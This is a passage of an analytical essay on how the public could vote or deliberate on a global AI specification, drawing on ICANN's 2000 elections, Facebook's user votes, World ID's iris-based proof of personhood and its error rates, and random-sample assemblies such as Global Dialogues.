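ICANN had aimed for at least 5,000 members, so it was delighted with these numbers. But more than half of the applicants dropped out before voting began. In *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), ten teams of researchers and campaigners from the NGO and Academic ICANN Study examined what went wrong. Three of the Study's members had stood as candidates and lost, and the group wanted more elections. More than 10,000 of the letters came back to ICANN undelivered, and many others probably went missing, particularly in countries that don't use the Roman alphabet. ICANN had built its servers for about 100 registrations a day, but on the busiest day they processed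 more than 24,000. Nobody knows how many people tried to register and gave up.

ICANN's turnout of 44.5% looks respectable only because it was measured against people who had already completed every step required before voting. About 407 million people used the internet in November 2000, and roughly one in 12,000 of them voted. In the United States and Canada, which had 167 million users, about one in 48,000 did.

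Africa had only 130 voters, the fewest of any region. According to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, they made up 0.0054% of the continent's dial-up users, or about one in 18,500. By that rough measure, online Africans voted at a higher rate than online North Americans. The main barrier was that only 0.3% of Africans had dial-up access. Many of those who did could only use email, while ICANN required people to register and vote on the web.

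Quaynor won Africa's seat with 67 votes, while Katoh won the seat for Asia and the Pacific with 13,913, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over*. A vote cast in Africa carried about 136 times the weight of one cast in Asia and the Pacific. ICANN's designers accepted this inequality because they expected a worldwide ballot for the remaining four seats to balance it. That ballot never took place, so although individuals voted, the seats were distributed by region.

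### National campaigns

On 22 May 2000, ICANN had 338 members in Japan and 41 in China. By the end of July, it had 38,931 in Japan and 33,670 in China. The surge began because many people in Japan feared that the only Japanese director was about to leave the board. Companies and industry associations set up the Japan ICANN Forum with strong support from the telecommunications ministry. Yahoo! Japan ran a front-page banner linking to the forum's instructions, which warned that the national interest could suffer if Japan had no representative.

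Many of the forum's member companies emailed their employees encouraging them to register, and later told them how to vote and for whom. Hitachi had to produce 1,500 registrations, so its management demanded three from every office and section, and a report showing that they had met the quota. The Hitachi detail comes from the Japanese critic Toshimaru Ogura, whose account appears in the ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001). Hitachi alone can't have decided the outcome, since Katoh, who worked for Fujitsu, beat his nearest rival by about 12,000 votes. But nobody can tell how many of his votes came from people following instructions.

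The Japanese campaign led to others. Organizers in China, probably including the national domain registry, offered registered members a chance to win a computer. Taiwan's membership grew from 18 to more than 9,000. Because many Chinese applicants registered late and their letters got lost, few activated their memberships, and China's leading candidate got only 1,750 votes.

In Germany the drive came from the news site Spiegel Online and an active community of programmers and hackers, and Germans made up 57% of applicants in Europe. The winner in Europe, Mueller-Maguhn, was a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Brazilians made up 80% of the applicants in their region, and a Brazilian won there.

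Large countries also made it harder for small ones to put up candidates, because anyone not nominated by ICANN's own committee needed endorsements from 2% of the region's members. In Asia and the Pacific this meant 768 people, and Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan had 765. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study couldn't explain the requirement of 768, because 2% of the 38,246 members in ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) is 765. ICANN probably used the count of 38,397 that it later published with the results, 2% of which is 768.

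Getting people to register is ordinary democratic politics, and members of the Japan ICANN Forum said they had checked the rules and broken none. They seem to have been right, because ICANN had hardly any rules about campaigning. Japanese civil-society groups still objected that ministries and employers were mobilizing people from above. They backed their own candidate, Yukika Matsumoto, who failed to reach the 2% threshold. Regional seats at least limited how many seats one country could win. Katoh's supporters cast 41% of all votes worldwide and outnumbered all the Europeans who voted, but they elected only one of the five directors.

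### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

The bylaws that provided for the election expired as soon as it was over, so the board could end such elections by not adopting new rules. In 2001 it appointed the ICANN At-Large Study Committee, led by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, to recommend what should happen next.

Bildt's committee decided against repeating the election in the same form. It found no way to identify people by their email addresses and be even moderately confident that nobody was cheating. Sending letters as well was complicated and could ruin ICANN's finances if the electorate were much larger. The committee also feared that determined minorities or single countries would capture the seats.

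These fears all had some basis, though nobody had shown that cheating affected the result. About 9% of the registration records were duplicates, and one person with several addresses could have collected several PINs. People now hope to solve this problem with proof of personhood. The Carter Center thought it "virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list", but its observer noted that the winners took their seats without controversy.

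The committee also doubted that many users cared. It invited all 143,789 people with valid registrations to subscribe to its announcements, and 5,985 did. Its online forum received 1,163 comments, more than half of them from six people.

Its solution was to restrict the vote to individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee, and to give them six of the 19 seats. Critics complained that this would shut out millions of internet users, Wagner reported in *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?* (2001). Hans Klein of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that an even split between users and industry would become six seats against twelve, according to notes in Harvard's *ICANN At Large Study Committee* (2001).

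The two sides drew opposite conclusions from estimates by the same company, VeriSign, which ran the .com registry. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study cited an estimate that over 80% of name holders were commercial organizations, and concluded that businesses would dominate the vote. Bildt's committee cited an estimate that over 75% of VeriSign's customers were individuals or firms with fewer than ten employees. Both estimates may have been right, since a firm with fewer than ten employees is still a commercial organization.

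The defenders of open elections thought most of the trouble came from haste, and that ICANN could have built bigger servers, translated its documents earlier, allowed more time for the post and written rules for campaigns. They also doubted that governments could represent users, partly because the committee of governments that advised ICANN met largely in private. Their case is reasonable on administration but weaker on identity, because the researchers themselves accepted that ICANN had little chance of preventing people from registering twice.

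In November 2001, the board accepted the committee's report and told ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, to start planning another election (ICANN, *At Large Study Committee Report*, 2001). Three months later, Lynn proposed replacing the users' seats with seats for governments. He called the idea of an at-large membership "noble but deeply unrealistic", according to a hostile reply posted to a mailing list under the pseudonym nettime's_roving_reporter (2002). Lynn thought the idea had distracted ICANN from its work. In CircleID's *The At-Large*, an organizer of the user movement recalled that some members gave up at this point, while others were outraged.

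A board committee rejected the government seats in May 2002, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal*, but ICANN did not bring back the elections. The bylaws it adopted later that year had a nominating committee choose eight of the 15 voting directors and gave users an advisory committee.

The five elected directors were too few to prevent this. Bildt's committee had foreseen the danger and wanted any later change to the structure to require a supermajority of the board. But with users' representatives holding six of 19 seats, a two-thirds requirement would have offered no protection, because the other 13 directors could have met it on their own.

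### Facebook's 30% rule

Facebook began holding user votes after protests over a change to its terms of use. The new terms, introduced in February 2009, seemed to let the company keep people's photos and messages even after they closed their accounts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, restored the old terms and promised users a say in future ones. Facebook would hold a vote on a proposed change if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

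In April 2009, Facebook users chose between the old terms and a new set of documents that the company had revised after consulting users. About 666,000 people voted, or about 0.3% of the 200 million users, and roughly three-quarters preferred the new documents. The vote wasn't binding, but this made no difference because Facebook also preferred the new documents.

In June 2012, Facebook proposed a new policy on how it used people's data. A campaign by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, produced enough comments to force a vote. About 343,000 people took part, and 87% wanted to keep the existing policies. The result would have bound the company only if 30% of its roughly 900 million users, or 270 million people, had voted, so Facebook adopted the new policy.

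That November, Facebook proposed to end the voting procedure and to allow itself to share data with services it owned, such as Instagram. It argued that the 7,000-comment rule rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. In the final vote, in December 2012, about 669,000 people took part and 88% opposed the changes. Facebook had a billion users by then, so the threshold was 300 million votes. Turnout fell far short of that, and Facebook ended the voting procedure.

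The 30% threshold did this only in combination with the rule for what happened if turnout fell short. If Facebook had promised to leave its policies alone unless 30% of users voted for a change, both of the 2012 proposals would have failed and the voting procedure would still exist. Instead, the disagreement point, which is the bargaining theory term for the outcome when the parties don't agree, was whatever Facebook had proposed. The company therefore had no reason to want a high turnout, and it controlled the website on which users would hear about the vote.

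Voting was easier on Facebook, where users were already logged in, than in ICANN's election, where voters had to wait for a letter. Only about one Facebook user in 1,500 voted in December 2012, which was still eight times the rate among internet users in ICANN's election. Easier access may have helped, but turnout was far too low to create a mass electorate.

### A world vote today

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, roughly three-quarters of humanity. The share was about 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. Most people in low-income countries would therefore be unable to take part in an online vote on a global AI specification, even if every connected person had an account and a ballot in a language they could read.

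A rule like Facebook's would require 1.8 billion people to vote, nearly three times as many as voted in India's 2024 general election, the largest any country has held. About 4 million would vote at the turnout rate of Facebook's last vote, and about half a million at the rate of ICANN's election.

A vote on AI safety might attract far more people than these rates suggest. ICANN was so obscure that in one survey nearly half of American "internet experts" could not identify it, and Facebook asked people to choose between long legal documents. Whether an AI system that nobody can switch off may run a power grid is easier to understand, and people may feel that more depends on the answer. However, we cannot predict from either case how many people would vote on such a question.

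Greater interest would also give governments and companies more reason to mobilize voters. Japan's membership grew more than a hundredfold in ten weeks because its officials and businesses feared losing one seat on a board that few people had heard of. A government that expected a strict AI specification to hurt its industry could do much more, and a company with a popular chatbot could show every user a message like Yahoo! Japan's banner. Drawing voters by lot would weaken such campaigns, because nobody could sign up a workforce for the draw.

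## Proof of personhood: World ID and the problem of one person with many votes

ICANN's posted PINs could not stop one person from registering several times. A worldwide vote on an AI specification would have the same weakness, and far more people would have a reason to exploit it. In a *Sybil attack*, one person poses as several to gain extra votes or weight. *Proof of personhood* defends against this by showing that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account, if possible without revealing who that person is.

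Bargaining on behalf of every person needs this defence as much as voting does. If the fisherman at the reservoir signs up under three invented names as well as his own, he holds four of the six lottery tickets. The Nash solution then gives him 0.79, compared with 0.48 when he was honest, and gives each farmer 0.48.

### Why somebody has to keep a list

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies networks of computers whose only contact is through messages. A computer in such a network has three ways to check whether two names belong to different machines. It can consult a trusted agency, test the machines itself, or rely on other computers it has already accepted.

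A network can test whether two names belong to different machines by setting a task that one machine couldn't do alone. If both names solve a hard puzzle within the same minute, two machines are probably behind them. But an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of an ordinary member can pose as a thousand members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another under any number of names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large system could meet. He pointed out that some networks that appeared to have no authority relied on ICANN, because they identified members by their internet addresses.

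Online votes and consultations have mostly relied on tests too. Filling in a form or deciphering distorted letters takes a person time and effort, which limits how many voters one person can invent. Simple software could already get round this in 2017, when bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US consultation on internet regulation. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual checks and finds problems with each. AI can solve the puzzles and fake the selfies, phone numbers are too easy to get in bulk, and fees exclude poor people.

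A live conversation no longer proves that the other participants are real people either. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. The example comes from World, a company that sells a remedy, and is quoted in Torpey's (2026) sceptical account of the product, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*.

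### How World ID works

World, formerly Worldcoin, is trying to build the central list that Douceur thought necessary. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded it, and its parent company, Tools for Humanity, makes the Orb, a sphere that photographs eyes. Services that accept World ID can choose among three levels of checking: a selfie, an official document or a visit to an Orb, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A world vote would need the Orb, because a selfie can't show that somebody has never enrolled.

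Enrolment starts on the phone, where an app creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The Orb then photographs the person's face and, in infrared, both irises. Its software checks that a living human is present, finds the edges of each iris and leaves out whatever the eyelashes and eyelids cover. It unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out differences in pupil size and head tilt. Filters then record two bits at each point of a grid on the rectangle, showing roughly whether there is a line there and whether there is an edge. The result is an *iris code* of more than 10,000 zeros and ones.

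To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes resemble random coin tosses, so they differ in about half their bits. Codes from two pictures of the same eye generally differ in less than 30%. The software tries several rotations and keeps the closest match, which lowers the average for different eyes to 45%, but only about one in six million pairs of different eyes falls below 38%. A threshold between 30% and 38% should therefore separate the two cases. These figures come from WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter in the project's white paper.

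The system compares each new code with every code that any Orb has already produced. If it finds no match, it adds an entry derived from the person's key to a public list of verified humans. The Orb encrypts the pictures, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies, but the codes must be kept so that newcomers can be checked against them. Dock, a company that makes identity software, reports that World now stores the codes using *multi-party computation*. In this method, several computers each hold a fragment of the data and do the comparison together, without any of them having access to a whole code.

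Suppose the holder of a World ID now votes on whether AI may run power grids. The phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the organizer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it proves that the voter holds the secret key to one of the entries on the list, but not which one. The phone also combines the secret key with the name of the ballot and scrambles them into a marker that nobody can turn back into the key. WorldDAO calls this marker a "nullifier hash". The same key and ballot always produce the same marker, so if the person tries to vote again, the organizer recognizes the marker and rejects the vote. A ballot with a different name produces a different marker, so nobody can use the markers to connect the person's votes on the two ballots. The voter can also seal a message into the proof, such as the answer "no".

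This protects voters much better than ICANN's election did, since ICANN had everybody's postal address. But the organizer doesn't know where anybody lives, so it couldn't reserve seats for Africa or Latin America as ICANN did. Voters would have to prove their place of residence with a second credential, which Adler and colleagues think is feasible, but somebody would have to issue that one too.

### Errors among eight billion people

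An eye scan that works for a company's front door may still fail as a register of humanity, because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of people. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the iris code, explains this with a familiar puzzle about birthdays. In a group of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. If a system wrongly matches two different people with probability p, the number of false matches to expect among N people is

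$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,p$$

Eight billion people make about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so even a false-match rate of one in a trillion would leave about 32 million pairs of strangers whom the system takes for the same person. The software would reject the second member of each pair for trying to enrol twice, which means roughly one person in 250. The risk rises as more people enrol. The last person would have to differ from eight billion earlier codes and would have a 0.8% chance of failing. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), calculates that at this rate a false match becomes more likely than not once 1.2 million people have enrolled.

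The table applies the same calculation to other false-match rates. The single-eye rate comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which made 1.2 trillion comparisons between two groups of people who lived far apart.

| False-match rate | Basis | False matches to expect among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Good face recognition | 32 quadrillion |
| 1 in 40 billion | One eye, at the strictest threshold in NIST's test | 800 million |
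| 1 in 1 trillion | Illustration | 32 million |
| 1 in 40 trillion | World's published rate | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | Both eyes, as Daugman calculates | 0.3 |

Face recognition would not work for this purpose, since each person would match about eight million others. At World's own error rate, its system would wrongly reject about one person in 10,000. That would be tolerable if people could appeal, but there is little evidence for the rate. The white paper describes a test on 2.5 million pairs of images in which the software made no mistakes. The images came from only 303 people, who make 45,753 pairs, and a test of this size could easily miss an error rate of one in 100,000. The figure of one in 40 trillion presumably comes from extrapolating far beyond the data, and the white paper acknowledges that the project needs larger and more diverse tests.

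Extending the curve is not necessarily a mistake. Daugman did it too, when the available databases allowed only about 10 million comparisons, and many people dismissed his predictions. Where he predicted one false match in 1.1 billion, NIST later measured one in 2 billion. At the strictest threshold NIST tested, he had predicted one in 92 billion and NIST found one in 40 billion, which is worse but of the same order of magnitude.

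Daugman's solution for the whole planet is to require a match on both eyes. A person's two irises are almost completely independent, so a false-match rate of one in 10 billion for each eye becomes one in 10²⁰ for the pair. By his formula, the chance of at least one false match is about even among 12 billion people, though he calls it unlikely, and about one in four among eight billion. However, one wrongly rejected person would hardly affect a world vote.

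However, requiring both eyes to match also makes it easier to enrol twice. A person who applies for a second World ID will succeed if the software fails to recognize just one of their eyes. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, the most accurate program missed about one true match in 175 when its false-match rate was one in 100,000. According to Daugman, making the false-match rate 10,000 to 100,000 times lower less than doubles the rate of missed matches. So at a false-match rate of one in 10 billion, the program might miss up to one true match in 88 for each eye, and fail to recognize at least one of a person's two eyes up to about one time in 44. If 1% of humanity each tried once to get a second World ID, as many as 1.8 million of them could succeed.

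This estimate is pessimistic because, according to the white paper, the Orb's cameras have more than ten times the resolution of ordinary scanners. However, it does not account for people trying several times. The white paper also considers the opposite rule, which rejects anyone with a match on either eye. This rule would catch nearly all cheats, but it would become unworkable after a few million users because it turns away so many honest people.

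The risk of being mistaken for someone already enrolled would differ between ethnic groups. Daugman measures how much random detail an iris contains and finds that it varies between these groups, from about 225 to 265 bits. A West African database measured 228 bits. At one strict threshold, a system that scanned one eye could enrol 278 million people from the group with the most detail before a false match became likely, but only 16 million from the group with the least. This implies that false matches are about 300 times as common in the second group. Scanning both eyes makes false matches very rare for everyone, but at a looser threshold, West Africans would be among the people most often wrongly flagged as enrolling twice.

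### Passports, friends and several issuers

Governments already keep lists of people, and India's Aadhaar programme has enrolled 1.4 billion. Anyone with two identities could have claimed two sets of subsidies, so the programme compared each new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. Governments can also prosecute people who cheat, which World cannot do.

But each government checks only its own list. A dual citizen would get two votes, and foreigners would struggle to find out whether a government had added a few million fictitious citizens. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Fraudsters also buy photographs of people holding up their passports, which makes online document checks less reliable.

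BrightID and Proof of Humanity try to verify people without governments or scanners by having members vouch for one another. BrightID users confirm people they know, and software looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously few links to everyone else. Newcomers to Proof of Humanity submit a short video, a deposit and an endorsement from an existing member, and other people can challenge the entry.

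Well before either of these existed, Douceur had shown how vouching fails. If three vouchers are enough for admission, three dishonest members can vouch for any number of people who don't exist. One dishonest person can also collect many identities without accomplices, by meeting different members under different names. A network of 9,000 honest members contains 3,000 separate groups of three, so this person could collect up to 3,000 identities. Members could prevent this by checking all newcomers at the same moment, which is hard to imagine with eight billion people. Douceur's proof doesn't allow for software that spots odd clusters or for people who challenge false entries. These must help, but neither network has had to protect anything like a world vote. BlockEden.xyz's *Pi Network's 18M KYC Army* (2026), a company blog post, puts BrightID among the systems that serve only particular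 applications.

Adler and colleagues proposed a more general design, the *personhood credential*. An issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity, gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The credential has to expire or require a fresh check periodically, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. The design relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography, and in 2024 it could do neither. The second assumption needs regular rechecking as AI gets better at mathematics.

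World ID is one possible credential of this kind, but Adler and colleagues want several issuers to coexist, so that none of them gains too much power and people can choose one they trust. Each person could therefore get one credential from every issuer. This works well against spam, because a spammer with five accounts can do far less harm than one with five million, but it is a serious problem for a vote. If there were five issuers, and a tenth of the voters collected all five credentials while everybody else had one, that tenth would cast 36% of the votes. The organizer couldn't remove the duplicates, because the credentials are designed to stop anyone from connecting them.

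With a single issuer the votes are equal, but whoever runs it controls the electoral roll. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could use its knowledge of the system to create fraudulent credentials for itself. In World's case, Altman also runs OpenAI, one of the companies that a global AI specification would bind. No one has shown that World has faked any credentials, but governments that distrust OpenAI could reasonably refuse to accept a register from a project that its chief executive co-founded, especially if they lost the vote.

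### Enrolment and regulators

By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined World's network and more than 18 million had verified themselves at an Orb, according to a press release from Eightco (2026), a company that has invested in World. About one human in 450 has therefore been verified. The gap between members and verified people already existed in April 2025, when Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* counted 12.35 million scanned people among 26.1 million World IDs. Since then World has verified about 380,000 people a month, and at that pace it would need nearly 1,800 years to reach eight billion.

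The worldwide total doesn't show where these people live, which a vote organizer would want to know. World has been particularly successful in Latin America, though a digital rights activist argued that this success rested on dubious grounds, Biometric Update reported in February 2026. World started scanning in Italy in January 2026. People in more than 150 countries can download the app, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). They still have to find an Orb to prove that they are human, and regulators have stopped the scanning in several countries.

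In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop collecting face and iris images, calling the practice "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that it had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency, WLD. The National Privacy Commission of the Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 because it found that the tokens were an "undue influence" that made the consent invalid. Torpey, who lists these rulings, also mentions action by the authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had since lifted their restrictions.

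World's defence is mainly about privacy. It promises in its developer documentation that the Orb deletes the pictures unless the user chooses otherwise, and states in its white paper that nobody can link a person's use of World ID across applications. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, told Fortune in October 2026 that people understand they are not handing their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and pointed out that the code is open for inspection. The company responds to the charge that the scans are unnecessary by saying that AI agents are making it hard to tell who is real.

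These are serious answers to the Hong Kong ruling, but they don't address the Kenyan and Philippine ones. People's data can be kept perfectly private even if poor people were paid to hand it over. This matters for a vote because payment affects who enrols. If people sign up for tokens, the register will contain many people who needed the money or lived near an Orb, and relatively few who cared about AI. Stopping the payments would presumably slow enrolment, which is already far too slow.

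### What a scan can't detect

A vote buyer can pay real, verified people instead of faking them. If World's 18 million verified users voted at the rate of Facebook's last vote, about 12,000 would take part. A buyer could match their votes by paying 12,000 other users $20 each (an invented price), or $240,000 in total. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people pass a credential check and then hand the account to a machine.

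World has a defence against people who lend their phones. Its product for the video service Zoom compares a live selfie with the picture from the Orb and with the video from the call before marking someone as human. One check lasts 24 hours by default, though an employer can extend it to 30 days. A similar check at the moment of voting would stop a vote buyer who had only the phone, but not a seller who took the selfie and then voted as the buyer wished.

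In a polling station, the curtain makes vote buying risky because the buyer can't see whether the seller kept the bargain. Voting by phone lacks that privacy, and World's marker could make the problem worse. If the organizer published the votes with their markers so that people could check the count, a seller could use their key to show the buyer which vote was theirs. Employers and violent husbands could demand the same evidence. One remedy is to let people vote again and count only their last vote, as Estonia does in its online elections. World's marker would allow this, since the organizer can recognize the second vote and replace the first with it. This helps only if the voter can get a moment alone with the phone before the poll closes.

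Employers could soon enrol their staff in World ID easily. World is offering to place Orbs in the offices of firms that use its product for Zoom, and several financial firms intend to sign up employees this way. They want to keep deepfakes out of meetings, and there is no sign that any of them wants to influence votes. But while Hitachi needed quotas to sign up its staff for ICANN's election, a firm with an Orb in its office would already have most of its staff enrolled.

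A state could do the same with a whole population. If a government of 50 million people sent every adult and child to an Orb, they would outnumber everybody now on World's list by almost three to one. The software would accept them all, because each would be a real person who had enrolled only once. The government could then tell them how to vote, or collect their phones. If it issued the credentials itself, it could create votes without real people. It could also keep its opponents off the register, for instance by restricting the scanning hardware, which Adler and colleagues consider a real danger.

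Other people would be left out unintentionally. Some were born without irises or have lost them, and refugees often have trouble getting or keeping the documents that other systems require. Some people object to eye scans on principle. In a bargain with one lottery ticket per person, each of them would have no say unless someone else held a ticket on their behalf, which would give that person two tickets.

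Even if the Orb scanned perfectly, every village had one, and nobody bought votes, World ID would prove only that every vote came from a different person. If four million people then voted on whether the power grid's limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, the organizer would know that nobody had voted twice, but not how many voters knew which limit was stricter.

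## Random samples and AI delegates in place of a vote by everyone

A thousand people could learn in an afternoon which limit on injuries is stricter, but nobody can teach that to four million voters. *Sortition* means choosing representatives by lot, as ancient Athens did for most public offices and many countries still do for juries. Instead of a vote, everyone gets an equal chance of being chosen. A lottery weakens campaigns like the one in Japan. It also makes it much harder for one person to pose as many, provided that recruiters meet people in person.

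A single person drawn at random to decide would be the random dictator from Dalrymple's bargain. If a thousand people are drawn instead, everyone still has the same chance of being chosen, and the result depends far less on luck.

### The arithmetic of the draw

Suppose the organizers draw 1,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, so that each person's chance is 1 in 8.2 million. They ask whether the power grid's limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In 19 draws out of 20, the share of the sample that wants the stricter limit will differ from the share of humanity that wants it by no more than about

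$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true share and n is the number of people drawn. If opinion is evenly split, this comes to 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand people describe humanity about as precisely as they would describe Belgium. The 669,000 people in Facebook's last vote couldn't do this, because they had selected themselves.

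A random sample needs more people when opinion is closely divided. If 52% of humanity wanted the stricter of two limits, a sample of 1,000 people would show a majority for the looser one about one time in ten. With 10,000 people, this would happen in about one sample in 30,000.

A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include, on average, about 178 Indians, 172 Chinese and 42 Americans. A country needs 8.2 million people to expect one seat, and nearly half of the UN's members have fewer. Iceland would get a seat in about one sample in 20, and Tuvalu in about one in 800. The sample would also provide little information about any single country, since the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for the Indians and 15 for the Americans.

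Organizers who dislike this can reserve seats for countries, but then people no longer have equal chances of being chosen. As a compromise, *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) offers survey designers a target that makes a group's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its population. The table shows roughly how four rules would allocate 1,000 seats.

| Rule | India | United States | Tuvalu | A Tuvaluan's chance compared with an Indian's |
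|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every person | 178 | 42 | 0.001 | the same |
| Seats by square root of population | 46 | 22 | 0.1 | 380 times |
| One seat per state, the rest by population | 145 | 35 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| Equal seats for every state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 146,000 times |

Organizers could give every state five seats and weight the answers by population, so that people count equally again. But five people would then represent India's 1.46 billion, and the whole sample would be about as precise as 75 people drawn at random. The margin of error would grow from 3 percentage points to about 11.

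### A lottery for the whole world

There is no list of everyone in the world, so the organizers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis chose places first. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they used a NASA database of population density to pick 100 points on the globe at random, with crowded areas more likely to be picked. Near each point they found a "community host", such as a library, a sports club or a faith group. The hosts recruited candidates mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, which also reached people with no phone or formal address. From the 675 candidates, a second lottery chose 100 who together matched the world's population by gender, age, region, education and attitude to climate change.

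According to the campaigning charity UNA-UK, about 60% of the members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, 70% earned $10 a day or less, and 32% didn't think the climate was in crisis. By comparison, ICANN's election had 130 voters in all of Africa. People didn't have strictly equal chances of being chosen, because each host decided whom to stop in the street, and a person who was never at home was harder to recruit.

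The members met online for 68 hours between October and December 2021. Their hosts supplied computers, internet connections and interpreters where necessary. A committee of nine experts chose the question, wrote the information booklet and picked the speakers. The question was how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". Members presented proposals at COP26, the UN climate conference, in November, but they didn't finish their declaration until December, after the conference had ended.

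Nicole Curato, who led the evaluation of the assembly, had also chaired one of its advisory committees. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with the digital divide and with English as the common language. Some members lived in war zones, and some thought they had come to learn rather than to deliberate. These problems are serious, but most would have kept the same people out of an online vote entirely.

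The format is still in use. By March 2026, a global assembly on climate and food security had completed its transnational sessions, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

### Global Dialogues

The most regular worldwide consultation on AI is Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, started to collect the public's views for AI developers and governments. About every two months, it puts questions to roughly 1,000 people recruited and paid by the survey company Prolific. In sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on an online platform called Remesh, they write answers in their own words and vote on other participants' answers. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a related process that could turn such answers into rules. Software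 looked for statements that had support across different groups, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

By the end of 2025, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries had taken part in seven rounds of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of participants trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. While 55% trust the chatbots, only about 34% trust the companies that make them.

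The eighth round, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, covered a question close to that of who should be a party. In it, 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to run an imaginary fund that would share out the wealth AI creates. For a new fund, 52% preferred a small team of experts, but once the fund operated worldwide, 69% wanted a large representative council. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48% chose expertise, 34% election and only 11% government appointment.

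The participants were not typical of humanity, which weakens the case these results make against having governments write the rules. Of the participants, 67% were under 35, compared with a little over a third of the world's adults. They were mostly urban, and 98% encountered AI at least weekly, while about a quarter of humanity is offline. The project acknowledges this and calls the round a structured dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll, though in its 2025 index it had earlier described its participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

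Hadfield, who is also at the project, measured how closely the first seven rounds of Global Dialogues matched the world's population. The index divides the world into groups, compares each group's share of the sample with its share of humanity, and calculates how much of the sample is allocated in proportion. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Global Dialogues scores 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continents and 0.60 for countries. The score falls to 0.34 when the groups combine country, gender and age. Even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79 for these combined groups, because there are 2,699 of them.

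Researchers can correct some of this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but a few answers then count heavily. A typical weighted round is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people, which implies a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 3. Weighting for town and country reduces the equivalent sample to 96, because so few rural people take part. The 69% who wanted a representative council would still be a clear majority with either margin. The margin doesn't reflect whether young people who do paid online surveys think differently from others of their age and country, and no weighting can supply the views of groups in which nobody took part.

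Much larger surveys have other gaps. The World Values Survey interviews about 57,600 people per wave, but it covers fewer countries and scores only 0.20 on the test by country, gender and age. The UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* needed 36 languages to cover 21 countries, which have 63% of the world's population.

The project chooses the questions with its partners. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, research labs, AI companies, governments and civil-society groups can all submit some. An organization can also become a "committed audience" by promising to take the public's views into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute made this promise for earlier assemblies in 2023 and 2024. This promise is easy to make, since an organization can consider the answers and then do as it had planned.

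### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI has gone further and changed some of the rules in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its AI models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible replies to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about how freely a model should speak about politics, sex and violence, or conspiracy theories.

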